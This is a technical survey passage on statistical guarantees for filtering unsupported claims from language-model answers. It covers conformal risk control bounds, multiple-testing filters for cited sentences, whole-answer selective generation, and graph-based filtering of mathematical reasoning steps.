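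$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{w} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}}\right), \qquad w = -W_{-1}\!\left(-\frac{1}{4n(m+1)^2}\right),$$

where $W_{-1}$ is a branch of the Lambert function, the inverse of $x e^x$. The value of $w$ grows only logarithmically with $n$ and $m$. For 2,354 answers and 100 steps, it is about 21 and the excess is at most 5.0 percentage points.

For losses that change gradually, Angelopoulos proves a much smaller excess, proportional to $1/n$ instead of roughly $1/\sqrt n$. The average loss must also cross α steeply and not come close to α again at a less strict threshold, because otherwise removing one answer could make the chosen threshold jump from one crossing to another. The result doesn't apply directly to claims, because their loss doesn't change gradually.

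A third result concerns selective classification, in which a model can decline to answer and the user limits the error rate among the answers it does give. If each output is a single claim, this is the pooled false-claim fraction. The loss is

$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{kept and false}\} - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{kept}\} + \alpha,$$

and its expected value is at most α exactly when the error rate among kept claims is at most α. Here β depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking of scores when one example is removed, which Angelopoulos suggests estimating by resampling the calibration data. The error rate among kept claims can then exceed α by at most β divided by the share of claims kept. The corollary in the paper leaves out that division, which matters for a filter that keeps few claims. A similar loss for longer answers, the number of false claims kept minus α times the number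 of all claims kept, would target the pooled fraction.

### A price for the number of thresholds

Aldirawi and colleagues prove a bound that covers the false-claim fraction without any stability condition. They assume that the answers are independent draws from one distribution, that the loss is between 0 and $B$, that the user fixed a grid of $m$ thresholds in advance, and that the strictest threshold has an expected loss of at most α. The expected loss of the filter is then at most α + D, where

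$$D(m,n) = B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}.$$

The average calibration loss at the chosen threshold is at most α. The true expected loss there exceeds this average by at most the largest gap between the two on the grid. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a large gap at each threshold, and summing these probabilities over the grid shows that the largest gap is at most $D$ on average. The proof uses only the fact that the chosen threshold passed, so it covers both the ordinary rule and the generalized search.

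With 100 thresholds, $D$ is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 answers, 2.5 for 5,000, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.8 for 50,000. Doubling the thresholds to 200 raises $D$ for 1,000 answers only to 6.1. A user who wants the expected fraction to be at most α can calibrate at α − D instead. For a 10% limit with 1,000 answers, they would accept only thresholds with a calibration average of about 4.4% or less. For a 5% limit with the same data, the adjusted target would be negative.

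Learn then test can provide the same kind of guarantee with almost the same margin. If a threshold's risk is at or below the certified level with probability 1 − δ, and its loss is at most 1 otherwise, its expected loss exceeds that level by at most δ. With δ = 0.5% and 1,000 answers, Hoeffding's margin is 5.1 points for thresholds tested in a fixed order, and adding the 0.5 gives 5.6. Conformal risk control needs a margin of only $1/(n+1)$ for monotone losses, but these general bounds don't give a margin that small for the false-claim fraction.

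Aldirawi and colleagues also show that a better proof can't remove the excess in general. They construct an example in which losses at different thresholds are independent, as in the coin-tossing example, and the rule exceeds α by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$, the same rate as in the upper bound. For real claims, losses at neighbouring thresholds are closely related, so the excess is probably far below $D$, but proving this would require an assumption about how the false-claim fraction varies with the threshold.

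Their experiments show how cautious the adjusted rule is. One used an object detector on photographs, with 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target loss of 0.33. The loss combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many. Over 3,000 random splits, the average test loss was close to the target for both the ordinary rule and a version that took the maximum after averaging, which is almost the same as the generalized search. Both exceeded the target in about 48% of splits, as expected from a rule that controls only the average loss and uses all of its allowance. The adjusted rule exceeded it in about 1% of splits and the rule with monotonized losses in about 2%.

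| Rule | Average detections kept | Splits with test loss above target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal risk control | 5.1 | 48% |
| Adjusted by D | 8.7 | 1% |
| Monotonized losses | 12.6 | 2% |

In this task, keeping more detections is the cautious choice, so the ordering is the reverse of claim filtering. The strictest threshold had an average loss of about 0.32. Since $D$ is 0.0375, the adjusted target was about 0.29, and the condition for an exact guarantee apparently failed. A claim filter doesn't have this problem because it can always delete every claim.

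### What the theory guarantees for the nineteen answers

With Hoeffding's bound and δ = 0.1, learn then test certifies no threshold in the 19-answer example. The margin is $\sqrt{\ln 10 / 38}$, or 0.246, which is larger than the 0.2 target, so even a calibration set with no errors would fail the test. An exact binomial test would do slightly better. When the filter keeps one claim, every loss is 0 or 1, and if the true rate were 20%, the chance of at most one error in 19 answers would be 8.3%. That is below δ, so testing in order from the strictest threshold would certify keeping one claim.

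| Rule at α = 0.2 | Claims kept out of five | Average false-claim fraction in the 19 answers | Guarantee for a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims correct | 1 | 5.3% | At most a 20% chance of any false claim |
| Monotonized losses | 2 | 10.5% | Expected false-claim fraction at most 20% |
| Generalized search | 5 | 15.8% | Expected false-claim fraction at most 51% |
| Learn then test, Hoeffding, δ = 0.1 | 0 | 0% | Nothing certified, so the filter deletes everything |

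The guarantees for the first two rules require only exchangeability. The 51% figure for the generalized search requires independent answers. It comes from Aldirawi and colleagues' bound with six thresholds, including the one that deletes everything. Prinster and colleagues' theorem gives no figure because the loss has jumps. At least 45 answers would be needed for the adjusted target α − D to be positive.

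The 51% is a worst case, and the true figure is probably much lower. If future answers have errors in the same proportions as these 19, every threshold has an expected false-claim fraction of 15.8% or less, so the filter meets its target with any of them. But 19 answers are weak evidence about those proportions, and the monotonized rule's 20% guarantee holds whatever the proportions are.

### The experiment on medical answers

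Prinster and colleagues compared the generalized search, monotonized losses and learn then test on Cherian and colleagues' medical answers, using the same claims and labels. Each rule used one threshold for all questions. The researchers set targets for the expected false-claim fraction from 0.5% to 10%. For each target, they measured the false-claim fraction and the recall of true claims, and averaged both over 25 random splits.

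The generalized search kept the measured fraction at or below the target throughout the range. Its recall was at least as high as that of the other two rules at every target, and often much higher. The ordering of the rules already implies that it keeps more text than monotonized losses, so the experiment mainly shows how much more. The measured fraction staying within the target is more informative, since the theory allows it to go over.

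How far the proven limit exceeds the target depends on the size of the calibration set. With 2,354 answers and 100 thresholds, $D$ is 3.7 points. A 10% target would have a proven limit of 13.7%, and a 0.5% target would have a proven limit of 4.2%, more than eight times the target. For the strictest targets, the evidence that the search works is almost entirely empirical. It comes from random splits of one dataset, which are a favourable test.

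The comparison with learn then test is harder to interpret. Prinster and colleagues call learn then test conservative because it uses concentration inequalities to get a guarantee that holds with high probability. A user who calibrates once and then filters thousands of answers may want that guarantee. Recall is lower partly because of it, and its benefit would appear in the worst few splits rather than in an average over 25.

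When the highest-scoring claim in an answer is unsupported, the monotonized loss is no lower than the all-or-nothing indicator. At a 0.5% target, one such answer in 200 is enough to reach the limit. The generalized search gives the same answer a loss of 1/17 if the filter keeps 17 claims and only the top one is false.

### How much text each guarantee keeps

The same α can allow many more answers with errors under false-claim-rate control than under an all-claims-correct guarantee. If a filter kept all 17 claims in a typical medical answer and each faulty answer had one unsupported claim, a 0.5% limit on the false-claim fraction would allow errors in 8.5% of answers, close to the 10% allowed by a 90% all-claims-correct target. A 1% limit would allow errors in 17% of answers, and a 6% limit would allow one in every answer. For a reader who cares whether an answer contains any error, the low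 end of Prinster and colleagues' range is the relevant comparison with the all-claims-correct results.

Those results used a 90% target. In Noh and colleagues' test, the basic filter, which also had a single threshold, kept only 2% of the claims in these medical answers. In Cherian and colleagues' experiments, a threshold that depended on the question kept 24%, or 39% with a learned score. The generalized search must keep at least as much as the basic filter at the same α if both use the same scores. It need not keep as much as the other two filters, because their thresholds were more flexible and one of them had better scores.

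Recall and retention also have different denominators. If a share $f$ of all the claims was false before filtering and a share $g$ is false afterwards, then, pooling over answers,

$$\text{recall} = \text{retention} \times \frac{1-g}{1-f}.$$

If a quarter of the original claims were false and the filter removed nearly all of them, a retention of 39% would correspond to a recall of about 52%. Comparing one filter's recall with another's retention therefore makes the first filter look better than it is, and the difference between the two measures grows with the share of false claims in the original answers.

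That share also determines how much a high recall shows about a filter. If fewer than 10% of the claims in an average answer are unsupported before filtering, a filter can meet a 10% target with perfect recall by removing nothing, as in the 19-answer example. Noh and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the share before filtering. After an uncalibrated filter had removed 3% of the claims, 44% of the answers still contained at least one unsupported claim. If each of those answers had one unsupported claim out of 17, the average false-claim fraction across all answers would be 2.6%, and if each had four, it would be just over 10%.

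The true figure is probably near the higher one or above it. Prinster and colleagues describe the generalized search as controlling the false-claim fraction tightly, which suggests that even at targets close to 10%, the fraction was near its target and the search was still removing claims. Unsupported claims are also likely to occur in clusters, because the labels depend on a reference answer that may leave out a whole part of a topic.

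Labelling errors, which can force an all-claims-correct threshold up, matter less under false-claim-rate control. If the labeller wrongly marked 2% of true claims as false, independently of one another, 29% of answers with 17 true claims would appear to contain an error, but the average false-claim fraction would rise by only about 2 percentage points. A filter with a 10% limit on that fraction can tolerate such mistakes without removing much more text, but one with a 0.5% limit can't. False-claim-rate control therefore probably keeps some true text in these medical answers that the all-claims-correct filters removed because of bad labels.

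## Cited sentences accepted one by one through multiple testing

*CiteGuard* (ICML 2026) tests each sentence of an answer separately. It works with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and a language model writes an answer that cites them. CiteGuard scores how well the evidence supports each sentence and converts the score into a p-value for the hypothesis that the sentence is unsupported. A multiple-testing procedure decides which hypotheses to reject, and CiteGuard keeps the corresponding sentences, called discoveries, with their citations. A supported sentence can still be untrue if the retrieved document is wrong.

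### A p-value for each sentence

A score can be turned into a p-value by ranking it against labelled examples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analysed this method for outlier detection, where the examples are ordinary data points and a discovery is a point unlike them. For citations, the examples are $n$ calibration sentences that someone has labelled as unsupported. If their evidence scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the new sentence scores $s$, its conformal p-value is

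$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

With 99 unsupported calibration sentences, a new sentence that scores above all but two of them gets a p-value of 3/100, or 0.03. If the new sentence is also unsupported and is exchangeable with the 99, it has a 3% chance of getting a p-value this low.

This formula doesn't use the supported calibration sentences. Jin and Candès developed a variant that does, and Lee and Ren (2025) start from it in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*. The variant counts the same unsupported sentences but divides by the number of all labelled sentences plus one. If the 99 unsupported sentences came from a labelled set of 330, the p-value in the example would fall from 0.03 to 0.009. The variant limits the probability that a sentence both is unsupported and has a low p-value, so it takes into account how common unsupported sentences are.

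### Ten sentences under four rules

Suppose an answer has ten sentences and the target is α = 0.10. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is within its limit, $k\alpha/m$. It then keeps the $k$ sentences with the smallest p-values. The table also gives the limits for two other procedures.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
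|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.0111 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.0143 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.0167 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.0200 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.0250 | 0.0239 |
| 8 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.0333 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.550 | 0.090 | 0.0500 | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.1000 | 0.0341 |
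| Sentences kept | | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The sixth p-value is the last one within its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, so the filter keeps six sentences. The fourth sentence misses its own limit but stays because the procedure keeps every sentence up to the largest rank that passes. To see why the rule works, suppose all ten sentences were unsupported. On average, 10 × 0.055 = 0.55 of them would get a p-value of 0.055 or less by chance. Six sentences actually did, so the estimated share of false discoveries among them is at most 0.55/6, or 9.2%. Keeping the seventh would raise the estimate to 0.80/7, or 11.4%.

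The Bonferroni correction keeps only sentences with p-values of at most α/m, here 0.01, which leaves two. Holm's procedure improves on this by comparing the smallest p-value with α/10, the next with α/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It keeps three. Both rules limit the probability of keeping any unsupported sentence to 10%, so they guarantee that all claims are correct with at least 90% probability, if "correct" means supported. On this list, they keep at most half as many sentences as Benjamini–Hochberg. *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) likewise uses conformal p-values to control either the false discovery rate or the probability of any false discovery.

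The Bonferroni and Holm rules also need more calibration data to keep any sentence from a long answer. With the formula above, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), so Bonferroni needs at least 99 unsupported calibration sentences to keep any part of a ten-sentence answer and 499 for a fifty-sentence one. Benjamini–Hochberg can work with fewer if many of the answer's sentences score well.

Under Benjamini–Hochberg, whether the filter keeps a sentence depends on the rest of the answer. Suppose the model added ten trivial sentences, each with a p-value of 0.001. The seventh sentence in the table would become the 17th of 20, with a limit of 0.085, and the filter would now keep it. The expected share of unsupported sentences could still be within the target because the additions dilute the errors, but a reader interested in the original content would be worse off. Bonferroni's limit would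 drop to 0.005, and the filter would keep only one of the original ten sentences.

### Dependence between sentences

The p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration sentences. If those sentences score unusually low, every new p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration sentences, the p-values of two unsupported sentences have a correlation of exactly 1/(n+2), or about 1% when n is 99. Even a correlation this small can raise the false-alarm rate of a test that combines many p-values. Fisher's combination test, when set to a 5% false-alarm rate, has an actual rate of 20.5% in large samples if there are three times as many test points as calibration points.

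Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false-discovery rate because the dependence between p-values is positive. Roughly, a higher p-value for one unsupported sentence never makes high p-values for the others less likely. The expected share of false discoveries is then at most $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of tested sentences that are unsupported. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) proves the same bound for a version that breaks ties between scores at random.

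However, the proof by Bates and colleagues assumes that the unsupported test sentences are independent of one another and of the calibration data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) states the same condition for tests of whether a model has memorised particular texts. Sentences in the same answer will often violate this condition. If a passage gives only the adult dose of a drug, a model might write several unsupported sentences about children's doses that all score well because they share most of the passage's vocabulary.

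Dependence between p-values can raise the error rate above the target even when each p-value is individually valid. Suppose an answer has two sentences, both unsupported, and the target error rate is α = 0.10. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps at least one sentence if either p-value is at most 0.05 or both are at most 0.10. Each p-value has a 5% chance of being below 0.05 and a 5% chance of being between 0.05 and 0.10. If the two are never below 0.05 together but always fall between 0.05 and 0.10 together, there is a 10% chance that one of them is below 0.05 and a 5% chance that both are between 0.05 and 0.10, so Benjamini–Hochberg keeps an unsupported sentence with probability 15%.

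Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that dependence can multiply the bound by at most

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m,$$

which is 1.5 for two sentences, 2.9 for ten and 4.5 for fifty. Their correction divides α by this factor. In the ten-sentence example it leaves one sentence, compared with three under Holm's procedure, which is also valid under any dependence. The weaker guarantee therefore keeps less text than the stronger one. For ten sentences, the Benjamini–Yekutieli limits are higher than Holm's only at the fifth and sixth ranks, and by only about 2%, so there is little reason to use the correction on answers of this length.

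The correction may also be unnecessary. If 30% of sentences are unsupported and the p-values rank each sentence only among unsupported ones, ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg at α = 0.10 has a worst-case false discovery rate of 0.3 × 0.10 × 2.93, or 8.8%, for ten-sentence answers. Jin and Candès's variant loses the 0.3 factor, so its worst-case bound is 29%.

### Exchangeable sentences and exchangeable answers

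All of this assumes that each p-value is valid, which may not be true if calibration pools sentences from many answers. Suppose 99 calibration answers contain one unsupported sentence each, and one bad answer contains 100, all with low scores. An unsupported sentence in a new, ordinary answer will outrank those 100, so it gets a p-value of 0.05 or less with probability 10%, twice what it should be. The average rate over all future unsupported sentences may still be 5%, if half of them come from bad answers, but the rate for ordinary answers is still 10%.

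Lee and Ren study data in which groups are exchangeable, as are members within each group, but members of different groups are not. For language-model answers, even this weaker assumption is doubtful. It requires that the order of sentences within an answer carry no information, and that an answer's length be unrelated to the reliability of its sentences. Cherian and colleagues used a claim's position as one of their confidence scores, which would be pointless if order carried no information.

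Under Lee and Ren's assumption, drawing one sentence at random from each calibration answer gives a valid p-value for each new sentence. The calibration sample size is then the number of answers, which can be small. For each combination of model and dataset, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* had 60 labelled answers and calibrated on 30 of them, so at a 95% target its all-claims-correct threshold was the highest of the 30 calibration values. Counting sentences instead would make such a dataset look much larger without adding any independent answers.

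Lee and Ren give an example where the p-values are valid but the false discovery rate of Benjamini–Hochberg substantially exceeds its target. They use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number that is large when there is strong evidence against a hypothesis and has an expected value of at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. For $m$ sentences and a target rate $\alpha$, the e-BH procedure keeps the sentences with the $k$ largest e-values, for the largest $k$ at which the $k$-th is at least $m/(\alpha k)$. This controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another.

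In their main construction, the e-value is zero if a sentence's score misses a threshold. Otherwise it is the number of calibration answers plus one, divided by one plus the number of drawn calibration sentences that are unsupported but also pass. The threshold for an answer depends on the calibration data and on the other new answers, but not on the scores in that answer. This makes the e-values valid, but it also means the threshold can be lenient only when the method filters a batch of answers together. When a system filters one answer at a time and uses the recommended setting, the threshold is about as strict as Bonferroni's. Power can also fall in other applications. When Madras and colleagues added e-BH to searches for patterns in model behaviour, the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same number of queries.

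All these guarantees also hold only on average over calibration sets. With 100 calibration points, Bates and colleagues find a real chance that a p-value cutoff of 0.10 lets through more than 15% of null cases, which here are unsupported sentences. With 1,600 points, exceeding even 12% is very unlikely. They also adjust the p-values to be valid, with probability 1 − δ, for the calibration set a user has. With 1,000 points and δ = 0.1, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

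### Results on FEVER and Natural Questions

*CiteGuard* tests its filter on Natural Questions and FEVER, a collection of short claims to check against Wikipedia. Without the filter, 28–31% of accepted claims were unsupported. With the filter at α = 0.10, the rate was below 10% according to the abstract and about 10% according to the lay summary. The filter kept 86–92% of the supported claims.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the filter keeps 89% of the supported ones, and 10% of what it keeps is unsupported. It would keep 623 supported claims and 69 unsupported ones, so almost a quarter of the unsupported claims would get through. This is still a large improvement on the unfiltered answers. The lay summary overstates the guarantee by calling the target the maximum acceptable fraction of unreliable sentences, because Benjamini–Hochberg limits only the expected fraction.

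A rate of about 10% would also be surprisingly high for the simplest version of the method, which computes p-values by ranking each claim only among unsupported ones. If 30% of claims are unsupported, the bound $\pi_0\alpha$ is 3%, and Bates and colleagues cite a later result that the actual rate almost exactly equals the bound. A rate near 10% would suggest that the p-values already account for the share of unsupported claims, as Jin and Candès's do, or that the calibration claims were not representative. In the first case, the rate would already be at its limit, and dependence between sentences could push it higher.

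These datasets are a limited test of filtering long answers. Annotators wrote FEVER's claims to stand alone, so a FEVER claim has no neighbouring sentences that share its evidence and mistakes. Many Natural Questions queries ask for a single name, date or fact. With one claim per answer, Benjamini–Hochberg, Holm and Bonferroni are the same rule. They can differ if the procedure runs on a batch of answers, but the guarantee then applies to the batch. Sentences in a long answer may also combine several passages or refer back to earlier sentences, which makes them harder to score. The 86–92% retention is good evidence that the scores separate supported from unsupported short claims, but it could be much lower in long answers.

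*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) covers longer text, scientific syntheses made of cited sentences, but limits a different error rate. Its method flags citations with low support scores so that it misses at most a chosen fraction of the unsupported ones. If it missed 10% of the 300 unsupported claims above and kept the same 623 supported ones, 4.6% of the kept claims would be unsupported. If 800 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported and the filter missed and kept the same shares, that figure would be 31%. Readers therefore cannot tell much about the kept claims from this limit unless they know what share of claims was unsupported before filtering.

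### Accepting or rejecting whole answers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, apply false-discovery control to whole answers. Their system either returns the model's answer unchanged or replaces it with "I don't know". Assuming independent questions from one source, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets that

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{answer incorrect} \mid \text{system answers}) \le \alpha.$$

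The probability is conditional on the system answering, so declining more questions doesn't automatically lower the error rate, as it would if empty answers counted as error-free.

Labelling takes less work because each answer needs one label instead of one per claim. Lee and colleagues reduce the work further by having a classifier label additional answers, and their guarantee includes a bound on the classifier's mistakes. The true error rate equals the rate according to the classifier, plus the share of returned answers it wrongly labels correct, minus the share it wrongly labels incorrect. The claim filters described so far treat their labels as error-free.

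However, Lee and colleagues' definition of correctness is less suitable for long answers. They count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto require the truth to entail the answer. If the question is where Lincoln was born, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky in 1812" would pass Lee and colleagues' test because it entails that he was born in Kentucky, even though he was born in 1809. A long answer could contain many such errors and still count as correct.

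Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, apply the same accept-or-decline rule to code but judge programs by running automatically generated tests. A program counts as correct if its probability of passing a random test is high enough, so the user must choose one tolerance for how often a program may fail tests and another for the share of incorrect programs. Accepting or rejecting the whole program makes sense because deleting its least certain lines would usually break it.

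Rejecting a whole prose answer because of one error can discard many correct claims. If answers contain 20 claims and each is false with probability 5%, independently, only 36% of answers are entirely correct. A selective generator that required every claim to be true and allowed 10% of its returned answers to be wrong could return at most 40% of answers, even with a perfect confidence score. A claim filter with a perfect score would keep 95% of the claims and remove every error.

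## Mathematical reasoning, where one false step undermines later ones

Deleting a line from a mathematical solution can break the argument even if every remaining line is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to find the sum of the solutions of (2x + 5)(x − 3) = 14. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept the correct answer of 1/2 and the statement that "the expanded equation" simplifies to 2x² − x − 29 = 0, but deleted the expansion step. In another example, it kept the total cost of 12 physical therapy sessions at $250 each but deleted the step that calculated the $250. A reader can reconstruct these steps in seconds, but the step missing from a long proof may be the hard part.

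### Why calibration overlooks a missing step

Suppose step $b$ relies on step $a$, both are true, and their confidence scores fall on either side of the threshold:

$$p_a < \tau \le p_b.$$

The filter deletes $a$ and keeps $b$. It keeps no false claim, so the answer counts as a success under an all-claims-correct guarantee and adds nothing to the false-claim fraction. Calibration for the all-claims-correct guarantee doesn't reveal the problem, because it uses only the scores of false claims. The filter could therefore meet its target even if every answer lost the justification for its conclusion.

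Filtering steps by a score threshold can keep a step but remove one it relies on. The only way to prevent this at every threshold is to ensure that no step scores higher than a step it relies on. Frequency scores can easily violate this condition. If five extra samples reach the same conclusion by different routes, the conclusion gets the highest possible score, while the steps of any one route get low scores.

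### A low false-claim fraction in a worthless proof

Annotators for Rubin-Toles and colleagues judged whether each step would be true if the steps it relies on were true. By that standard, a ten-step solution with a sign error in step 1 and correct algebra afterwards has a false-claim fraction of 10%, although the final answer is wrong and the later steps establish nothing. Even if every solution were like this, a filter with a 10% limit could keep them all in full. With one error among $n$ steps, the fraction is $1/n$, so it shrinks as more steps depend on the error.

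Judging each step only by whether it is true would catch many of the later steps, but it would also accept true statements that the model reached by invalid reasoning.

The ten-step solution would fail under an all-claims-correct guarantee. But if the filter deletes step 1 and keeps the nine steps that rest on it, every remaining step is correct according to the annotators' labels. Both guarantees therefore need a different definition of success for text in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

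### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues call a sequence of distinct steps $(y_1, \dots, y_n)$ coherently factual if, for every $i$,

$$y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),\ X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}}.$$

Here $X$ is the question and $C_{\text{true}}$ is the set of facts that a solution may take for granted, which depends on the question. A solution can usually assume that √2 is irrational, unless the question asks for a proof of it. The paper doesn't formally define "deducible", since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. Annotators instead judge whether each step is deducible.

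The definition doesn't require the steps to be relevant or to reach an answer. Any opening portion of a coherently factual sequence is also coherently factual, so an unfinished solution can pass.

### Filtering a graph of steps

The method represents each solution as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that relies on it. A step's ancestors are all the steps it relies on, directly or indirectly. GPT-4o drew the graphs, with instructions to record reliance even where the reasoning was wrong. At each threshold, the filter removes the low-scoring steps and then any step that has lost an ancestor. This is equivalent to ordinary filtering with each step's score replaced by the lowest score among the step and its ancestors:

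$$q_v = \min_{u \,\in\, \{v\} \cup \mathrm{Anc}(v)} p_u.$$

In the earlier example, $b$'s score drops to $p_a$ or lower, so the filter can no longer keep $b$ without $a$. The underlying scores are frequency scores, and the version that worked best for strict targets averages each step's score with the median score of the steps that rely on it.

Calibration works as before, except that a threshold is now safe only if it and every stricter one leave a coherently factual sequence. If the solutions are exchangeable, the same ranking argument gives

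$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the kept steps are coherently factual}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds even if GPT-4o's graphs are poor, provided that annotators judge the filtered sequences themselves. But the number of labels needed to judge every possible subset of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the solution. It takes fewer labels to label each step once and use the graph to infer whether a sequence is coherent. The guarantee then depends on the graphs, because a missing arrow can hide an unsupported step.

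Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked the first ten GPT-4o graphs by hand. All ten met the method's conditions, and turning them into ideal graphs took 1.8 edits on average. Of the first ten graphs from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, only four met the conditions, and the average was 10.7 edits. The method also needs text in which later claims depend on earlier ones. When the researchers tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles.

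### How many steps survive

The main experiment reused Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 solutions to MATH problems, with a calibration set of 50. The researchers calibrated on step labels, which take less effort to collect, and tested against direct human judgements of the filtered sequences. The graph filter's success rates stayed within the theoretical bounds, while the claim-by-claim filter fell short of its targets for coherent factuality. When 90% of outputs were coherently factual, the graph filter kept close to 80% of the steps, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. GPT-4's original solutions contained an error 28% of the time, so the graph filter had to repair about two thirds of the faulty ones to reach 90%.

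Two simpler ways of using dependence did worse on these problems. Applying the claim-by-claim filter and then removing unsupported steps overshot the target and kept less text for a given target. Treating each solution as a chain, in which every step relies on all earlier ones, also kept less text at most targets. The chain method did better on FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems, probably because those solutions are closer to chains.

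Coherence made the outputs easier to use but no more complete. At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as for the claim-by-claim filter. The researchers gave the filtered steps back to GPT and asked it to complete the solution. GPT's error rate before filtering had been 28%.

| α | Error rate after completing coherent steps | Error rate after completing claim-by-claim steps |
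|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 19% |

They also asked GPT-4o whether filtered outputs contained an error, in cases where the two methods' outputs differed but were equally correct. It misjudged 19% of the coherent outputs and 37% of the others.

The 80% retention may not carry over to other models and problems. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) tested the graph filter on 202 MATH problems with solutions from GPT-5-mini, which averaged 7.3 steps. At α = 0.1 the filter kept only 3.3 steps per solution, although 81% of the solutions were fully correct before filtering. Frequency scores caused part of this loss. One solution had 12 correct steps but used Vieta's formulas, which the model's other samples rarely used, and at α = 0.06 the filter deleted all 12.

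Hittesdorf and colleagues then learned a score from about 30 features. With this score, the same filter kept an average of 6.0 steps at α = 0.1, and nine of the 12 steps in that solution. Success rates at α = 0.1 were just under 90% with both scores. At α = 0.05, even the learned score kept an average of only 2.3 steps. The learned score depends heavily on a step's position and connections in the graph, so it may not work as well on reasoning that is well organised but wrong.

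### Stopping before the first error

A system can also avoid unsupported steps by deciding when to stop. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) score the whole solution so far each time it grows and stop when the score passes a calibrated threshold. The kept portion always includes everything its steps rely on. The score combines a learned estimate of risk with a penalty for each added step. The proof requires that the score never fall as the solution grows, and the penalty is meant to be large enough to ensure this.

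The table shows their results for a 90% target on MATH, on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and on general-knowledge questions.

| Dataset | Claim-by-claim: success rate | Claim-by-claim: steps kept | Stopping: success rate | Stopping: steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 62% | 57% | 91% | 35% |
| GSM8K | 70% | 37% | 92% | 27% |
| General knowledge | 87% | 20% | 90% | 25% |

The claim-by-claim method missed its target by far more in mathematics than on general knowledge, as expected if dependence between steps is the cause. The stopping rule's disadvantage is that it loses everything after the stopping point, including steps that don't rely on the suspicious one.

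Wang and colleagues also calibrated the rule for the opposite goal, keeping every correct step with 90% probability. The outputs then contained an average of about 0.5 incorrect steps each. Only 9% of the kept steps on MATH and 12% on GSM8K were incorrect, but if no solution had more than one incorrect step, about half the solutions would contain one. A low fraction of false claims therefore doesn't show whether a proof is correct.

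### Sampling another solution

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) selects among whole solutions instead of editing them. The model writes 20 solutions, and a second model scores each step on the assumption that the previous steps are correct. The system multiplies the scores within each solution, discards solutions whose product is below a threshold τ, and either returns one of the rest at random or abstains. The "posterior" in the title is the model's distribution over solutions, restricted to those that pass.

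Abstaining has a fixed weight of 0.1 before the restriction. If $m$ of the 20 solutions pass, the system abstains with probability

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,m/20}.$$

That is 10% when all 20 pass, 18% when ten pass and 69% when only one does.

The loss is 1 if the returned solution contains any false step and 0 otherwise, so the guarantee is an all-claims-correct one. Each step's label, like its score, is based on the assumption that the previous steps are correct. Because the system returns solutions intact, a solution with no false steps is valid from beginning to end and therefore satisfies the definition of coherent factuality without needing a graph.

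For calibration, let $w_i(\tau)$ be the number of solutions to problem $i$ that pass and contain an error. The expected loss on that problem is

$$\hat H_i(\tau) = \frac{0.9\,w_i(\tau)/20}{0.1 + 0.9\,m_i(\tau)/20}.$$

The loss can rise with τ if a correct solution drops out before a faulty one, so Emmenegger and colleagues make it monotone in τ before applying conformal risk control. This had little downside here, probably because the loss averages over 20 solutions. The finite-sample guarantee applies when a solution is chosen from those 20. When solutions are sampled from the model's full distribution, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration samples per problem.

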